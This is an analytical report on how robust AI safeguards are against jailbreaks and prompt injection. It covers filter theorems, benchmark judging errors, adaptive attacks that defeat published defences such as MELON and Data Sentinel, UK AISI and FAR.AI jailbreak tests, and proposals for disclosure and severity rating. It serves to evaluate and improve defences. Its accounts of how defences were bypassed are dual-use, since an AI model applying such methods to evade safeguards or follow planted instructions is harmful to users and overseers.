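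A separate theorem shows that even an output filter with more computing power than the model can miss harmful replies if the harm is hard to recognise from the text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of customer. They accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Many replies about weapons probably fall between these cases, since an expert could recognise dangerous instructions that a small classifier might miss.

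Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This follows from their theorems as a claim about guarantees for all models, but a filter can still stop most attacks on a particular model and make the rest harder. The main theorem doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model, though a developer who trusted such a filter might as well use it in place of the model. It also doesn't cover detectors with access to the model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's probe. The contrived model in the proof has to decrypt the hidden request before it can obey it, so a detector could in principle find the request in that activity, but the proof does not show that any detector would recognise it.

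## How robust current systems prove under test

The theorems of Ball and colleagues concern what a filter could guarantee in principle. Researchers have to attack current systems to learn how often they fail in practice. In these tests, some systems look almost unbreakable and others almost unprotected. The difference is partly real and partly due to how the researchers ran their tests.

### What a success rate depends on

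Many tests use a fixed list of attacks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, compared the ordinary safety ratings of 39 models with their scores on AILuminate Jailbreak, a benchmark of text and image attacks. All of them did worse under attack. Using a fixed list means every model faces the same attacks and the test is easy to rerun, but developers can train against attacks they have seen, so a better score may only mean that a model resists the attacks on the list.

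Adaptive attacks avoid this problem because the attacker keeps changing the method until something works. Their results are harder to compare, since a low success rate can mean a strong defence or a weak attacker. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts, as the Best-of-N results showed.

Most studies use a language model to judge which replies count as successful jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared their automated judges with human labels for 600 replies. After reviewing the disagreements, they found that the judges missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the other replies.

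Errors of this size make weak attacks look stronger and strong attacks look weaker. If an attack works in 100 of 10,000 attempts, judges with these error rates would catch about 76 of the successes and wrongly flag about 228 of the failures. The measured success rate would be 3 per cent instead of 1. If it works in 6,000, the measured rate would be about 47 per cent instead of 60. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests, judged every apparent success a second time. This removes false alarms but can't recover jailbreaks that the first judge missed.

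A model can also comply with a harmful request but give a useless answer. StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, therefore scores how specific and convincing answers are, as well as whether the model refused. But convincing instructions can be wrong. A jailbreak can also make a model less capable, an effect that Nikolić and colleagues named the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. Some attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, for example, had this effect on Claude Opus 4.

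Developers probably can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* as evidence that this loss of capability disappears as models become more capable. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's own universal jailbreaks produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

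### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported tests of twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best from four kinds: gradient search, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and a contest for human attackers.

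Gradient search was used against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a model without safety training made five attempts per session, saw the result of each, and learned from 32 sessions for every example. The guided search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks and could send the target up to 800 queries.

Ten of the twelve defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two to stop jailbreaks. The researchers tested most of the ten on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model uses tools such as email and a calendar. An attack succeeds if the model carries out the hidden instructions. The table covers seven defences that can be added to an existing model.

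| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | User tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Separate classifier | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
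| PromptGuard | Separate classifier | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75 per cent of the same scenarios. A developer who ran only the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. When the adaptive search worked against undefended Gemini, it typically needed only 13 queries.

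MELON, a defence against instructions planted in untrusted text, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model takes the same actions in both runs, the instructions for them probably came from the untrusted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, an automated search for attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about how MELON works. When the search was given full details of the defence, it produced instructions that applied only when the model was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

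Data Sentinel also relies on a secret. It asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the input, and treats the input as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in every case by redefining the assigned task, so that a model told to judge the mood of a text instead classified the text as spam or not spam.

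Defences that change the model's training did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. An attack on StruQ worked in every case. To test defences against jailbreaks, the researchers used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Their attacks got past Circuit Breakers on every request, and past RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, on 98 per cent. The types of attack that beat RPO were the same ones that worked without it.

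People also defeated every defence in the contest, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON. But in the one scenario where people faced MELON, it cut the share of submissions that worked from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. MELON failed by the researchers' standard because some attacks succeeded, but a company that monitors accounts would still benefit if attackers had to make nearly 30 times as many attempts.

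Nasr and colleagues are right that none of these defences is robust, but they overstate some of their broader claims. They write that the two prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, yet Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent. They expect that a larger search would close this gap, but did not run one. They also write that all the filters greatly reduce a model's usefulness, but PromptGuard barely reduced it, though it also stopped almost no attacks.

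The researchers left out defences that fix the model's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because hidden instructions can't change such a plan and the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. These defences work only for a limited range of tasks and do little against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the one giving the instructions. The study's direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from RPO and Circuit Breakers, and neither resembles the layers of classifiers that protect the best-defended chatbots.

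### Hours of expert work

UK AISI tests deployed systems of that kind with the companies' cooperation. It measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, and it has found one in every system it has tested. Its report covers models released up to October 2025.

In the best-known result, testers tried to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. They jailbroke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took them over seven hours, and they had to develop a new attack. This is the 40-fold increase the institute reports. It shows that companies can make jailbreaking much harder, but two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute also found recent systems that could be jailbroken with basic, widely available attacks.

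In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same work, Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on the skill of one team, whose methods improve from year to year. A system that takes as long to break as its predecessor may therefore be better defended. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

More capable models are not necessarily much harder to attack. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It found a weak positive relationship, with differences in capability accounting for about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition covered a range of attacks on models that use tools, so the result may not hold for requests about weapons.

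Tests of a single model give better evidence that capability is not the main factor. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model was equally capable in both tests, so the difference must come from the safeguards or the requests themselves. Davies and the institute both attribute it mainly to the companies' investment in protecting against biological misuse. The institute adds that some subjects are easier to defend because they have fewer harmless uses, which would also contribute to the difference.

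The latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. Models with openly available weights are much harder to protect, because anyone who runs one can train away its refusals and switch off any separate classifier. The developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

The institute doesn't name the systems behind these times, so outsiders can't use them to compare companies. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, published such a comparison in July 2026. Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, through the companies' programming interfaces.

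The researchers collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for example as a gap in a fictional technical document. The rest add elements such as a role for the model, an encoding or a follow-up question. The techniques can be combined into over 100 million variants. The researchers drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

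The researchers tested these variants with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests asked for specific technical details without stating a harmful purpose, and half were openly harmful. Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so they ran the tests in three stages.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share on which the variant had to work |
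|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A variant that passed all three stages in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. Each reply had to satisfy three automated judges, which scored whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
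|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's variants were far more effective. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of them were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. Even so, the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Both kinds of variant worked best on the same combinations of model and domain.

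The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models. This agrees with UK AISI's finding that companies defend best against biological misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, therefore exaggerates when it says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. A variant had to work in only one domain to be counted.

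The announcement also puts the cost for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 at $24, while a table in the full report gives $206. The lower figure probably divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher one estimates what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a first jailbreak:

*price per attempt × variants tried × attempts per variant*

This estimate also accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks. It assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so it is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would actually cost. The models ranked in the same order when the researchers varied their assumptions.

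The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. If the judges miss 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks, a variant that worked every time would score only about 76 per cent on average, barely enough to pass the final stage. The researchers also didn't check whether the instructions were accurate. They argue that the jailbreak tax is unlikely to explain such large differences between models, which seems reasonable.

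### What zero successes can rule out

It is harder to interpret the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share *p* of all variants are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random variants include none is

*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰*

This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003, so the test gives 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.3 per cent of the variants work. But 0.3 per cent of 100 million is 300,000. The result is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among combinations of these 67 techniques. To rule out even one with the same confidence, FAR.AI would have to test 95 million variants.

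The calculation assumes that every variant was equally likely to be chosen, which is only roughly true because the researchers spread their sample evenly over the 23 core strategies. It also assumes the judges would have recognised a working jailbreak. The sample used to check the judges included 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two earlier models from the same companies. None of these replies was a real jailbreak, so nobody knows how many jailbreaks they would miss on such models.

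The $14,000 estimate is the same for every model and domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, including biological weapons on Grok 4.5. It therefore reflects how much testing FAR.AI did and can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 500 expert-guided variants are better evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are robust, although the calculation doesn't apply to these variants because they weren't random. The variants worked extremely well on the weaker models, so they would probably have exposed any similar weaknesses in these two.

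FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, its comparison, though large, can therefore show that a model is easy to break, as it did for Grok and Gemini, but not that a model is robust. FAR.AI accepts this limit and presents resistance to these fixed attacks as a minimum standard.

FAR.AI put GPT-5.5 through the same test at the end of June and found no universal jailbreaks. But CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that UK AISI had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness before June, or UK AISI may have used a kind of attack that FAR.AI excluded. Either way, FAR.AI's result alone would have been misleading about how well GPT-5.5 resists expert attackers.

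### Later reports of jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol has also become public. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported on 3 August that it had got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which had announced its zero result for the same model five days earlier. The two results don't conflict if the jailbreak was not among those FAR.AI tested. The article doesn't explain how the jailbreak works or how often it succeeds, so it shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can be broken but not how easily.

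Claims about Fable 5's robustness depend heavily on what counts as a "universal" jailbreak. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* repeats Anthropic's statement at launch that testing had found no universal jailbreaks. But according to CNAS, Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 also reports UK AISI's early successes against the model. FAR.AI requires a universal jailbreak to work on 75 per cent of the requests in one domain, while Anthropic has asked for detailed answers to the vast majority of questions, so UK AISI's successes could meet one definition and not the other.

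Published reports also omit some of the jailbreaks people have found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a specific way to report jailbreaks. Both companies require researchers who report jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to sign confidentiality agreements, which can prevent them from publishing even after the company fixes the problem. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

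Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he has a stake in the subject, but the restrictions he describes are in the companies' published terms. The absence of a public jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a model is secure, especially against requests for help with weapons, where careful researchers would not publish their methods anyway.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

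Counting jailbreaks gives a trick that works for one minor task the same weight as one that removes nearly every safeguard. After the US government's restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic began developing a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. According to Quartz (2026), the rating depends on how much ability an attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily the attacker can turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover.

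The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a similar draft in November 2026. The draft uses four scores, each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*.

| What the Forum's draft scores | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
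| Capability scope | One particular action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the others measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for the rating, so a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new can't rate highly, however easy it is to use. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

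The two scales differ mainly in form and in how many companies support them. Tom's Hardware calls them strikingly similar and says Anthropic may have helped write the second, though it found no confirmation. Both scales compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic judged Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 the same way, so it would rate low on either scale if Anthropic's tests were right.

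This comparison can also make a rating depend on the weakest safeguards in the industry. Suppose two models are equally good at writing malware, but one is easy to jailbreak. A jailbreak of the other gives attackers no new capability, so it scores 0 for capability gain. If the developer of the easily jailbroken model fixes it, the score for the other model's jailbreak rises, even though the jailbreak itself hasn't changed. The score makes sense as a measure of added risk, but it's a poor measure of how well a company's safeguards work.

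Both scales cover only cyberattacks, not chemical or biological weapons, where companies have invested most in safeguards and where the confidentiality agreements apply. As described, neither scale separately scores how reliably a jailbreak works or how quickly the developer fixed it. Each rating also applies to a single jailbreak, so it can't show that one model has hundreds and another has none that testers could find.

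The scales also don't specify who should grade jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers currently rate jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to understate their severity. They propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them by a public standard and pass them to every affected company. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs of ordinary software flaws since 1988. The tool will work only if AI companies choose to respond to the reports.
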